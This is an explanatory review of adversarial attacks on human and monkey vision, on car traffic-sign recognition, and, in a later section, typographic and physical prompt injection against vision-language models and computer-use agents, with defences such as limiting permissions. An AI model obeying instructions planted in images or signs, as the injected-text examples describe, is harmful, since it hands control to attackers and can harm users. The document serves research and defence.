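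The effect was modest. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 22 were less accurate with the attack than with the upside-down pattern. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) appears to report the same experiment and estimates that the attack raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points. In the same paper, 50 other people who had unlimited time to view cat and dog pictures still misclassified 13.5% of the attacked pictures, compared with 8.9% of the controls, so the large changes may have hidden some useful details.

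Their main experiments used smaller changes, of at most 2 to 16 levels, and no time limit. In one, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture side by side. For example, one version was altered to push networks towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", although the picture showed neither. When asked which looked more like a cat, people chose the "cat" version slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels. Their choices depended on whether the question was about cats or trucks, so they were not simply picking the more distorted picture.

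Earlier studies disagreed about how similarly people and networks respond to adversarial images. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often predict the label a machine would give to an adversarial image. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, attributed much of this agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When they controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell almost to chance. Many of the images in these studies were artificial patterns or had obvious alterations. Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments provide better evidence about subtle changes, but the effects they found were much smaller.

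### Why 52% is different from a network failure

With changes of at most 2 levels, people chose the version favoured by the attack on 52% of trials, when guessing would give 50%. Suppose the change decided the answer on a fraction q of trials and people guessed on the rest. Then

0.52 = q + (1 − q)/2, which gives q = 0.04

So the change would have decided about 4 answers in 100. A network not used to design the attack chose the favoured version 85.3% of the time, which gives a q of about 0.71.

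The question also made people's answers easier to influence. Both versions showed the same object and neither answer matched it, so the object could not guide the choice. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people what a single picture showed, they made relatively few errors, even with changes of 16 levels. A small change can therefore influence a choice between two wrong answers without making people mistake one object for another. By contrast, the networks that Elsayed and colleagues used to design their images misclassified every attacked image, even though the correct answer was available.

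Part of the gap exists because the researchers could calculate how each pixel affected their networks but not how it affected a brain. They could only hope that changes designed for the networks would also work on people. Even among networks, the attacks worked less well on two that the researchers had not used to design them, succeeding 57% to 89% of the time. Veerabadran and colleagues also point to differences in how people and networks learn and process images. People see a moving, three-dimensional world and use vision for much more than naming objects. Their visual cortex also has many feedback connections, which most image networks lack.

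### Larger changes and robust networks

Attacks on people work much better when researchers design them with a robust network, one trained on attacked images to resist small changes. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people pictures for 200 ms and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. With the largest image changes in the main comparison, about 90% of answers did not match the original animal. When the researchers designed the changes to make people choose a particular wrong animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Equally large changes designed with a standard network had almost no effect.

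Gaziv and colleagues measured the size of a change as the square root of the sum of its squared pixel differences, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Their largest change in this comparison was 30. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so a change of size ε corresponds to a typical change per value of

255 · ε / √150,528 ≈ 0.66 · ε brightness levels

A change of 30 is therefore about 20 levels per value. The next table uses this conversion for Gaziv and colleagues' result.

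| Study | Size of change, in levels out of 255 | Viewing time | Task | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | At most 32 | 63 or 71 ms, then random patterns | Choose between two categories | Error rate 4 to 9 points higher than with the upside-down pattern |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | At most 2 | Unlimited | Choose which version looks more like a category | 52% follow the attack; chance is 50% |
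| Gaziv and colleagues | Typically about 20 | 200 ms | Name one of nine animals | About 90% no longer name the original; about 60% name the chosen animal |

The 90% figure does not show that people misperceived the picture, because a change that large leaves room to draw features of a new animal over the old one. Someone who then reports the new animal may be describing the picture correctly. Tramèr and others showed that an attacker with a budget above 20 can change people's answers without any model, by pasting a small object into the picture. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, blending in part of a photograph of the target animal did not work, so the network's changes clearly used the budget more efficiently than a simple blend. Pasting in a small, clear animal would have been a harder comparison.

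The researchers found similar disruption in people at viewing times from 100 to 800 ms, so the effect did not depend on a rushed glance. They did not test careful inspection over several seconds.

### Designing a picture for chosen neurons

An attacker who wants to control particular neurons through the eyes needs to know which pictures excite them. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, worked this out for V4, an area in the middle of the monkey's visual pathway. Their method has four steps:

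1. Show the monkey hundreds of pictures and record how strongly each electrode site responds.
2. Fit a model that predicts each site's response from the activity of an artificial network processing the same pictures.
3. Start with random pixels and adjust them until the model predicts the desired response.
4. Show the new picture to the monkey and compare the recorded response with the prediction.

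The fourth step makes this a strong test, because a model can predict responses to ordinary photographs and still fail with an image unlike any it has processed. MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test* reports that the models predicted responses to natural images with nearly 90% accuracy, but responses to the synthetic images with only about 54%. That was still accurate enough to be useful, since target neurons were on average about 40% more active with the synthetic images than with natural ones.

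Exciting one site while keeping its neighbours quiet was harder. *Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis* (Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, 2018), an early conference version, reports preliminary results for both goals. The researchers pushed 41 of 62 sites beyond their highest response to any of 640 natural pictures when they tried only to excite a site, but succeeded with only 19 when they also tried to hold the others at baseline.

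Other groups have used similar methods in V1, the area used in the attack simulations. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, researchers designed several different pictures to excite the same mouse V1 neuron. They then altered the neuron's best picture in random directions. Pixel by pixel, the altered pictures were closer to the best one than the designed pictures were, but they produced only about 55% as much activity. A V1 neuron's response therefore depends on which pixels change as well as how much they change.

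Pictures can also reduce a neuron's activity. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes a search for the pictures that excite macaque V1 and V4 neurons least. The search focused on neurons that respond to most pictures to some degree, because a neuron that is usually silent has little activity to reduce. In the simulation, jamming holds a neuron below its threshold whatever the eyes see, so it does not have this limitation.

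### Sensitive neurons and stable perception

Bashivan and colleagues' synthetic pictures look nothing like ordinary scenes, so a viewer would notice them at once. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, instead made small changes to photographs. They recorded from 21 sites in one monkey's inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the visual pathway for recognising objects. Each evening they could update their model with the day's responses and design better attacks for the next day. Over the last five of the six days, the response to their smallest change grew 2.7-fold.

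That change had a size of 1, which is less than turning one black pixel white. When people were asked whether a changed picture and its original were identical, they answered correctly 51% of the time, which is about chance, yet the monkey's neurons responded measurably. With a change of 10, pictures from the category a site normally responded to least made it fire about 310 times a second on average, compared with the roughly 216 normally produced by the category it responded to most.

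Guo and colleagues then compared the IT sites with units in artificial networks, dividing each response change by the site's or unit's normal variation between pictures. Units in a standard network were about ten times as sensitive as the IT sites, and those in two robust networks were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. The true gap between IT and the robust networks may be larger, because the researchers knew all of the networks' connections when attacking them but had only an approximate model of the monkey's brain.

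Guo and colleagues compared individual sites and units, but perception depends on many neurons together, so their comparison does not show that robust networks see as reliably as monkeys or people. Suppose the brain recognised a dog by averaging the activity of 1,000 neurons, and an attack used the largest image change allowed to push one of them two standard deviations above normal. The average would rise by only 0.002 standard deviations, and the animal would still recognise the dog.

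Guo and colleagues propose two explanations for why perception seems stable even though neurons are sensitive. Perception may be less stable than scientists assumed, or the brain may correct errors by combining signals from neurons. Gaziv and colleagues' results with people give some support to both. Their attacks targeted the final category instead of a single neuron and changed most people's answers, so perception can be disturbed. But the image changes had to be about twice as large for people as for a robust network, and far larger than those that disturbed single IT sites.

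### Steering several sites during natural viewing

*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment that targeted patterns of activity across several sites. The researchers recorded from three monkeys, typically at ten IT sites at a time. On the first day, they showed the monkeys 10,000 to 11,000 photographs to fit their model. Overnight, they designed changes to new photographs, which they tested the next day.

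In one example, a site that fired between 54 and 294 times a second for the original photographs averaged 514 for the altered ones, while six neighbouring sites changed little. Across broader tests, the researchers moved activity in the chosen direction by an average of 2.7 standard deviations, which was about 2.6 times their measure of unwanted change.

That ratio makes the control look more precise than it was. The measure divides the total unwanted change by the square root of the number of other directions, so that groups of different sizes can be compared. Ten sites have nine other directions, so the divisor is 3. Multiplying the ratio by 3 gives a total unwanted change of about 3.1 standard deviations, slightly more than the intended one. The unwanted changes varied between photographs and partly cancelled when the researchers averaged over several, which could help if later brain areas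 combine information over a second or two. Nobody knows what happened in the rest of IT, which contains about 10 million neurons.

The researchers also imitated the way a monkey looks around a natural scene. They cut eight pieces from each of 12 smartphone photographs and showed each piece for about 180 ms, with a 20 ms gap between pieces. The attacks were nearly as strong as in the ordinary laboratory test (2.9 compared with 3.2 standard deviations). However, the monkeys had to keep their gaze still, and the researchers had prepared every altered image in advance.

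Preparing images in advance matters because, in the model, no single pattern works on every picture. The attacker has to compute a new pattern for each view, which typically took the researchers 5,000 steps. An attack through augmented-reality glasses would need to do this several times a second while predicting where the wearer would look next. It would also need recordings from the wearer's neurons, or a model accurate enough to replace them.

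We also don't know what the monkeys perceived. The altered pictures looked almost unchanged to the researchers, who did not test whether the monkeys recognised objects any differently. In research on people, *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) tested tiny image changes on models fitted to human brain scans, and notes that the effect of these changes on real brain responses is unknown.

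### Flashing images and seizures

An attacker can trigger seizures in some people with flashing images, without a model of the victim's brain. About one person in 4,000 has photosensitive epilepsy, in which flashing lights or high-contrast stripes can trigger a seizure. It is most common in children and teenagers. Flashes at about 15 to 25 a second are the most dangerous, particularly if they are bright, fill much of the visual field or contain saturated red.

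Each flash makes many V1 neurons fire at nearly the same time. Inhibition limits this response in most people, but it appears to be weaker in photosensitive people. Repeated flashes can therefore draw more and more of their neurons into synchronised firing, which may then spread beyond the visual cortex. Covering one eye with a hand helps because many V1 neurons combine signals from both eyes. Closing both eyes may not be enough, since bright flashes pass through the eyelids.

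In the best-known case, an accident on 16 December 1997, an episode of *Pokémon* on Japanese television alternated red and blue frames about 12 times a second for several seconds. Ambulances took about 685 viewers to hospital, most of them children, and many had no history of seizures. Newspapers later reported some 12,000 children with milder complaints, such as headaches and nausea. Anxiety after the news coverage may explain many of those complaints, so 12,000 is a poor estimate of how many people the flashes harmed.

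Broadcasters in Japan then adopted limits on flashing, as British television had already done. Web accessibility guidelines set a similar limit of three flashes a second, with exceptions for small or dim flashes. Software can check a video against such rules by measuring changes in brightness and red, which is much easier than finding an adversarial change designed to go unnoticed.

People have also used flashing images as weapons, without having to break into their victims' devices. In 2008, attackers posted flashing animations on a forum run by the Epilepsy Foundation, an American charity. In December 2016, someone sent a flashing image on Twitter to the journalist Kurt Eichenwald, who has epilepsy, with a message saying he deserved a seizure. He had a seizure after opening it. In 2019, attackers sent similar images to followers of the Epilepsy Foundation's Twitter account.

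In the Eichenwald case, a Texas grand jury indicted the sender for aggravated assault and treated the image as part of a deadly weapon. The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 created a specific offence of sending flashing images electronically with intent to harm someone with epilepsy, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence does not cover people who post such images carelessly. Platforms can reduce the risk from both deliberate and careless posts by not playing animations until the user chooses to.

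### Images compared with flooding and jamming

| Attack | Access needed | Neurons reached | Precision | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered picture that biases a judgement | Control of a picture the person sees | Much of the visual system, mostly slightly | Can favour a category | Tested while the picture is in view or just after |
| Picture designed for chosen neurons | Control of the picture, and recordings from the target's brain | Up to a few dozen measured sites; effects elsewhere unknown | Moderate, and better at exciting than suppressing | Each picture tested for 100 to 180 ms |
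| Flashing image | A way to show or send it | Much of the visual cortex, and more if a seizure spreads | Very low | A seizure can outlast the image by minutes |
| Flooding (simulated) | Control of an implant that can stimulate single neurons | 57,731 or 115,462 targets | Single neurons in principle; random in the tests | One 0.25 ms step; spike count recovers in 200 to 300 ms |
| Jamming (simulated) | Control of an implant that can silence single neurons | The same number of targets, but nearly the whole network fell silent | Single neurons in principle; random in the tests | 100 ms; spike count recovers in 600 to 1,100 ms |

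An ordinary picture can make V1 as active as flooding does, even though flooding targets many neurons. In López Madejska and colleagues' simulation, the unattacked network fired about 88,700 more spikes in 100 ms of a white flash than in 100 ms of the grey screen that followed. Only one of the 18 flooding settings added more spikes than that. Unlike the flash, flooding is meant to force its spikes all at once.

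No image in the simulation suppressed spiking nearly as much as jamming, which always left fewer spikes than the quietest unattacked interval. An attacker who controls only the image can remove the light that excites V1 but not V1's other inputs. The clearest advantage of controlling an implant would be the ability to silence the cortex itself.

Precise image attacks also require access to the brain, which removes much of their advantage over direct stimulation. The monkey experiments stimulated the brain with pictures instead of electrodes, but they needed electrode recordings to find out which pictures would work. An attacker without such recordings can still use a robust network to influence what people report, or a flashing image to provoke a seizure, but cannot target individual neurons.

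A flashing screen in front of a visual prosthesis's camera might make many electrodes fire together, so an attacker could disturb the user's brain without breaking into the device. Strong stimulation of V1 can cause seizures even in people without photosensitive epilepsy. Besides capping the total current, designers could filter rapid flashes out of the camera's picture.

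## How well do attacks on artificial vision models survive in real scenes?

An attacker without access to the internal systems of a car or a prosthesis has to work through its camera, and light, distance and the lens all alter the image. Researchers have overcome many of these obstacles, sometimes with a few stickers, but most of the high success rates they report are for single frames. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested 30 combinations of attack, sign and commercial car, and only two worked.

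### How tiny changes add up

In its standard mathematical form, an adversarial image is an ordinary picture x plus a small change δ that makes a model's error as large as possible:

maximise J(x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here y is the correct label. J is the loss, which grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct label. The limit ε keeps the change small, often to a few of the 255 brightness levels.

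An attacker who knows the network can calculate, for every pixel, whether brightening or darkening it raises the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a fast method that moves every pixel by the full limit in the harmful direction:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and keeps the total change within the limit. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes it as a widely used benchmark.

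A toy program shows why this works. It sorts grey pictures of 100 by 100 pixels into stop signs and speed-limit signs. It multiplies each of the 10,000 brightness values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, then adds up the results. A positive total means "stop sign", and one particular picture scores 0.30. The attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by one level (1/255) and brightens all the others by the same amount. Every change now lowers the score, by a total of

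10,000 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.39

The score falls to −0.09 and the label becomes "speed limit", although no pixel has changed by more than one level. If the attacker had chosen the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out and the score would typically have moved by only 0.004.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable mainly because their parts mostly behave almost linearly, which lets many small changes to a picture add up. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption of linearity and found that it failed. A picture and its adversarial version did not lie in the same linear region of the network, and the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. Adding up small changes is enough to fool a simple model, but it does not fully explain why real networks are fooled.

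### What printing and a camera do to faint noise

Suppose a camera blurs the toy picture by averaging each 2-by-2 block of pixels, and the original is smooth enough to keep its score of 0.30. If neighbouring weights have unrelated signs, the changes within each block partly cancel, and the attack keeps only a quarter of its effect. The attacker can avoid this loss by changing all four pixels of a block in whichever direction lowers the block's total score. The table shows how far four attacks lower the score. An attack succeeds if it lowers the score by more than 0.30.

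| Attack on the toy program | Drop in the file | Drop after the blur |
|---|---|---|
| Fine pattern, 1 level | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Pattern of 2×2 blocks, 1 level | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Pattern of 2×2 blocks, 3 levels | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Fine patch on 5% of the pixels, each changed by half the brightness range | 2.5 | 0.63 |

The visible patch still works in real scenes, though it loses three-quarters of its effect. A faint pattern can also work, but only if the attacker designs it for the camera.

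In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran the first such test with printed pictures. They printed attacked pictures on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone, indoors and roughly straight on. They gave the cropped photos to Inception v3, a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. The next table shows the network's accuracy when the attack changed no pixel value by more than 16 levels.

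| Method | Attacked picture, in the file | Attacked picture, photographed | Unaltered picture, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast: one large step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Iterative: many small steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Iterative, towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

Printing and photographing the attacked pictures did not weaken the crude method, but the method that was most effective on digital images became the least effective. The model was only 11 percentage points less accurate on photos of that method's pictures than on photos of unaltered ones. With changes limited to 4 levels, the gap was one point. Each result is based on about 100 pictures, so small differences may be due to chance.

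This attack was less effective in photos of printed pictures when Kurakin and colleagues selected pictures that had fooled the network with high confidence in digital form. The network labelled 87.5% of those photos correctly, compared with 60.0% for randomly chosen pictures. The researchers suggest that high confidence depended on precise combinations of pixel values that printing destroyed. In separate digital tests, changes in brightness and contrast did little to stop the attacks, but blur, random noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80–90% of the iterative ones.

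*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes attacks adapted to the printer and camera, which those of Kurakin and colleagues were not. The researchers photographed printouts and used the network's outputs for the photos to improve the pattern. Ordinary attacks stopped working once printed, but the adapted ones, with limits between 2 and 16 levels, reduced accuracy on photos to zero in many cases. The adapted attacks worked poorly in the original file, as the one-level block pattern does in the toy example.

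Faint noise can still fool a model after being printed and photographed if the attacker can test it beforehand with the same kind of printer and camera and knows roughly how the victim will view the page. But a camera in a car approaching a road sign sees the sign from a different distance in every frame.

### One pattern for many views

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) tested physical attacks from a moving platform and concluded that a car would misread an attacked stop sign only from a small range of distances. They asked whether anyone could make a pattern that works under most viewing conditions, and wrote that adversarial images might otherwise be a curiosity with little practical importance.

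Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that it was possible. Their method, Expectation Over Transformation (EOT), optimises one pattern over many simulated views:

maximise E[ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

E is the average over randomly chosen views t, each with its own angle, distance, lighting and camera noise. P is the probability that the network gives the attacker's chosen label y* to the altered object x′ in that view. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises visible difference d from the original object. At each step, the program draws new views and adjusts the pattern to improve the average, so changes that help from one angle but hurt from another tend to disappear.

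Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern designed to make the Inception v3 network classify it as a rifle, and a baseball with a pattern designed to be classified as espresso. They took 100 photos of each from many viewpoints. The network classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 photos and gave another wrong label in 16. It classified the baseball as espresso in 59 and gave another wrong label in 31. It classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

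This reliability requires a larger change. In the simulated tests, the average colour difference per pixel was about 100 times larger for three-dimensional objects than for flat pictures. A pattern that must work from more views generally has to be stronger, which is one reason robust physical attacks tend to be visible.

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) used a visible, printable patch instead of trying to hide the change. They optimised it over many background pictures and random positions, sizes and rotations so that it would work in scenes the attacker had never seen. In their demonstration, a network identified a banana on a table with 97% confidence. When the patch was placed beside the banana, the network reported a toaster with 99% confidence. They attribute the error to the network having to give one label to a scene with several objects, where the patch stands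 out more than any real object. On a phone app built by someone else, the patch worked only when it filled a large part of the picture.

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known physical attack, which targeted a stop sign. The researchers combined simulated views with real photographs of signs, avoided colours that a printer could not reproduce, and confined the changes to black and white stickers that looked like graffiti. The stickers made a network output the wrong label the researchers had chosen in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of frames filmed from a moving car. However, the researchers had built the network themselves and knew its weights. They also measured only the labels it gave to frames, not the effect of those labels on a car's driving.

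A car must also find a sign before reading it, which requires a detector. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, fooled two standard detectors, including with physical objects, but needed large changes. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition, in drive-by tests.

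### Thirty attempts on four commercial cars

Wang and colleagues tested whether such results hold across four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. Two could recognise stop signs, and three could recognise 25 mph speed-limit signs. The researchers recreated three published sticker attacks, including Eykholt's, and designed each against two public detectors because the cars' own software was secret. They ran each of the 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car three times.

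The tests took place on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. Each car started about 50 m from the sign and approached at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the car did not show the sign on its display when the driver needed it. This criterion is stricter than requiring one misread frame, because the whole recognition system has to fail. But a successful attack does not show that the car would have driven through a junction.

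Only 2 of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against networks the attacks were not designed for. Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs.

The overall average understates the danger to owners of that car. An attacker who bought or rented the same model could try the six stop-sign designs, find the two that always worked, and use only those. But 28 failures are good evidence that a sticker designed on a public detector will not fool cars in general. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous, because they count every car sold by five brands, though they tested only one model from each of four brands.

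### A car that remembers the sign

One possible reason for the failures is that some cars store the signs they detect. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to each stationary car for 1 or 3 seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must work throughout the approach, because the car can store a sign after detecting it for only one second.

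The researchers express this as

chance of hiding the sign = the product of fᵢ^(d / (n · v · t)) over all n stretches of road

In the formula, d is the length of the approach, fᵢ is the share of frames in which the attack works on stretch i, v is the car's speed, and t is how long the car must detect the sign before storing it in memory. The next table applies the formula to the three attacks when the attacker has full knowledge of the detector: Eykholt's and two that the researchers abbreviate as SIB and FTE.

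| Distance from the sign | Eykholt's stickers | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average over frames | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Estimated chance of hiding the sign throughout | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

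Eykholt's stickers worked almost perfectly beyond 20 m but poorly between 5 and 15 m, so a car that remembers the signs it has seen would usually register the sign in time to display it.

Memory cannot explain all the failures, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks and the car that the stickers fooled had it. The stickers probably also failed because the cars' detectors differed from the public ones.

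The formula treats each stretch of road as an independent chance, but success at one distance probably makes success at the next more likely. In the car tests, every combination worked either three times out of three or never. The formula also counts a sign as seen even if the car detects it late. At 35 mph, a car braking hard at 7 m/s² needs about 17.5 m to stop, even if it reacts instantly. A sign that stays hidden until the car is 15 m away may therefore appear on the display but too late for automatic braking.

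The slow test speed probably also made the sign harder to hide. If an attack works in 90% of frames over 30 m and the car needs one second to store the sign, the formula gives a 24% chance that the sign stays hidden for the whole approach at 5 mph and a 75% chance at 25 mph. The chance is higher at 25 mph because the faster car has fewer opportunities to detect the sign.

A car's memory of signs it has detected helps attackers who fake signs. If the car has five chances to detect a sign and an attack has a 50% chance of working each time, the attack hides a real sign only 3% of the time but makes a fake one appear 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues applied their formulas to SIB on six detectors it had not been designed for and estimated success rates of 12.4% for hiding signs and 64.2% for faking them. They tested only hiding attacks on the commercial cars, so the low success rate in those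 tests is weak evidence about fake signs.

### From a missed frame to a missed stop

A driving system has further stages between the detector and the brakes. In *AdROD* (2026), a simulated car begins to stop after detecting a stop sign in three frames within a short period, two of them consecutive. Eykholt's stickers failed to produce the attackers' chosen label in about 15% of frames, which would be about nine frames over 3 seconds at 20 frames a second. The network might give some of those frames another wrong label, but if it correctly read three close together, including two in a row, a car with this rule would still stop.

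An attack can make a vision model miss many objects without affecting how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a study in which attacks caused more than 70% misdetection but did not affect a complete system with tracking, planning and control. It also cites a successful attack on a different task, in which Sato and others used a patch on the road to make an automated lane-keeping system leave its lane before a driver could react. Lane-keeping adjusts the steering continuously, so it may have less time to correct an error.

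Attacks on stop signs can also make a whole simulated driving system fail. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested five published attack patterns on a stop sign in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car stopped correctly at an unaltered sign but braked late and passed the altered one. A weak detector may have contributed, since its detection rate for the unaltered sign was only 75%.

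A car with stop signs marked on its map could stop at one even if an attack kept it from detecting the sign. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, lists the absence of map data as a condition for a patched sign to lead to a traffic violation. However, the map might not include temporary signs at roadworks.

Newer attacks also target the later stages. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) presents a fixed pattern for the outside of another vehicle. The attack uses motion, which made early attacks fail. As the victim's car moves, its view of the pattern changes, and the researchers designed the resulting errors to form a believable path over time. The aim is to make the car brake hard or give up overtaking.

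Success also depends on the target and the driving manoeuvre. A traffic light looks small to the camera, and an attacker cannot cover its lamps with stickers. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) adds that the same patch has to work whichever colour the light is showing. In *Safety2Drive* (2025), a set of driving tests, patches clearly reduced object detection when vehicles passed in opposite directions but had little effect during right turns. Camouflage showed the reverse pattern, so a single success rate for "physical attacks" would hide such differences.

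### Placing a patch in a reconstructed scene

Testing an attack by driving past a doctored sign thousands of times would be unsafe. Two benchmarks, APRICOT and REAP, use real photographs, but each photograph fixes one viewpoint, distance and background. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses three-dimensional reconstructions built from photographs of real places. Yuan and Zhang designed a patch for one view, attached it to an object in the reconstruction, and moved a virtual camera around the object without changing the patch.

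Researchers tested image classifiers and detectors in 59 scenes with everyday objects and 28 driving scenes, using more than 2,400 images. An attack that worked in the original view often failed outside a narrow range of distances and angles. Designing the attack patch to work across many views widened that range. The tests used single images and did not include a car responding to them.

Yuan and Zhang checked the method against photographs of real patches in seven scenes. The overall success rate in the reconstructions agreed with the real one to 99.30%, compared with 93.54% for a simpler method that digitally warps a patch and pastes it onto a picture. The simpler method sometimes predicted high success from close, slanted views in which the real patch almost never worked. An overall average can therefore hide serious errors in conditions that matter for safety.

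*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a test on a real 35 mph sign with two printed bars covering about 19% of it. Four networks each classified photos taken from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 m. The unprotected networks were right in 6 of 16 cases, and versions with the paper's defence were right in 12 of 16. The attack was therefore still effective against ordinary networks in 2026, but the test covers only about the last third of a second before a car travelling at 30 mph passes the sign.

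### Words that a model obeys

Vision-language models take pictures and text as input and produce text. Because they can read text in a picture, attackers can use a much simpler method than adjusting pixels. In a typographic attack, the attacker writes a misleading label or an instruction where it will appear in the picture.

Printed words are well suited to attacks through a camera, because people design letters to be readable from different distances and in poor light. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that an earlier system, SceneTAP, chose wording, fonts and positions that fitted the surroundings, and that its text still misled models after being printed and photographed again. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that placing text in a picture worked better on large models than adjusting pixels with gradients,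 and needed little computing power. The attacker also doesn't need to know the model's weights.

Some of these models control machines or advise people. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) examines the danger for wearable cameras and cites CHAI, an attack in which misleading text in the surroundings took over the decisions of AI systems that control physical devices. A model may obey a sign telling it to ignore its plans, which a person would probably just find strange, because the model's real instructions also arrive as text.

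*Devil in the Lens* also covers text that nobody intended as an attack. A shop sign or a slogan on a shirt could mislead the model, so a defence that checks only for suspicious wording would miss some failures.

Attacks on programs that operate a computer from screenshots avoid most physical obstacles, because a screenshot involves no printer, lens or change of angle. An attacker who controls part of a page can set exact pixel values, which only resizing or compression may alter, so even faint noise has a better chance of working than on a road sign. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) describes how browser agents and computer-use systems can encounter hostile text in web pages and applications. Font size and visual conditions affect whether the text works, and vulnerability differs between models.

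Here, too, one wrong answer does not mean the whole system has failed. To cause harm, a program must read the text, accept it as an instruction, choose a harmful action and have permission to carry it out. As an invented example, suppose these steps succeed in 95%, 50%, 60% and 20% of the cases that reach them. The attack would change the model's plan in about 28% of all cases but cause harm in fewer than 6%. A test of such a program should count both outcomes. Limiting the program's permissions can reduce harm even when the model remains easy to mislead.

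### Ordinary pictures that models misread

Models also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. The adversarial formula defines an attack as the worst change within a limit, whereas ordinary reliability depends on how often a model fails under its usual conditions. A network may therefore do well on average and still have a weakness that only a deliberate search would find.

In one part of their experiment, Kurakin and colleagues measured how often a network fails without an attack. They selected unaltered pictures that the network had labelled correctly as digital files, then printed and photographed them. The network misread between 4% and 23% of the photos, depending on the batch, even though they were well lit and taken nearly straight on.

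Hendrycks and others searched for such failures in unedited photographs. In 2019, they released a collection containing only pictures that a standard network had misclassified. Another standard network labelled only about 2% of them correctly. The score is low partly because of how they chose the pictures, so it doesn't measure the network's accuracy on everyday photos. But it shows that different networks make many of the same mistakes, even without an artificial pattern in the image.

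Real graffiti can cover an important part of a sign by accident, and bars covering 19% of a sign might confuse a network even if nobody had optimised them. Researchers should therefore also test a second sign with random stickers of the same size and colours, which would show how much of the effect comes from the design. Elsayed's experiments on people used upside-down patterns for the same purpose.

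### Does resistance to small changes carry over?

The usual defence is adversarial training, which makes networks robust by training them on attacked pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues found that it reduced the error rate on attacked pictures of handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, and on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. Even on this simple task, training with random noise of the same size gave little protection, with error rates of 86% to 90% on attacked digits.

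The reverse is harder to test, because natural changes are often much larger than the limit in the formula. If the light dims by 20%, a white pixel falls from 255 to 204, a change of 51 levels, but people can still read the sign. A network that tolerates every change of up to 16 levels is not guaranteed to tolerate this one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes the same point about weather and camera defects and proposes training networks on models of natural variation instead.

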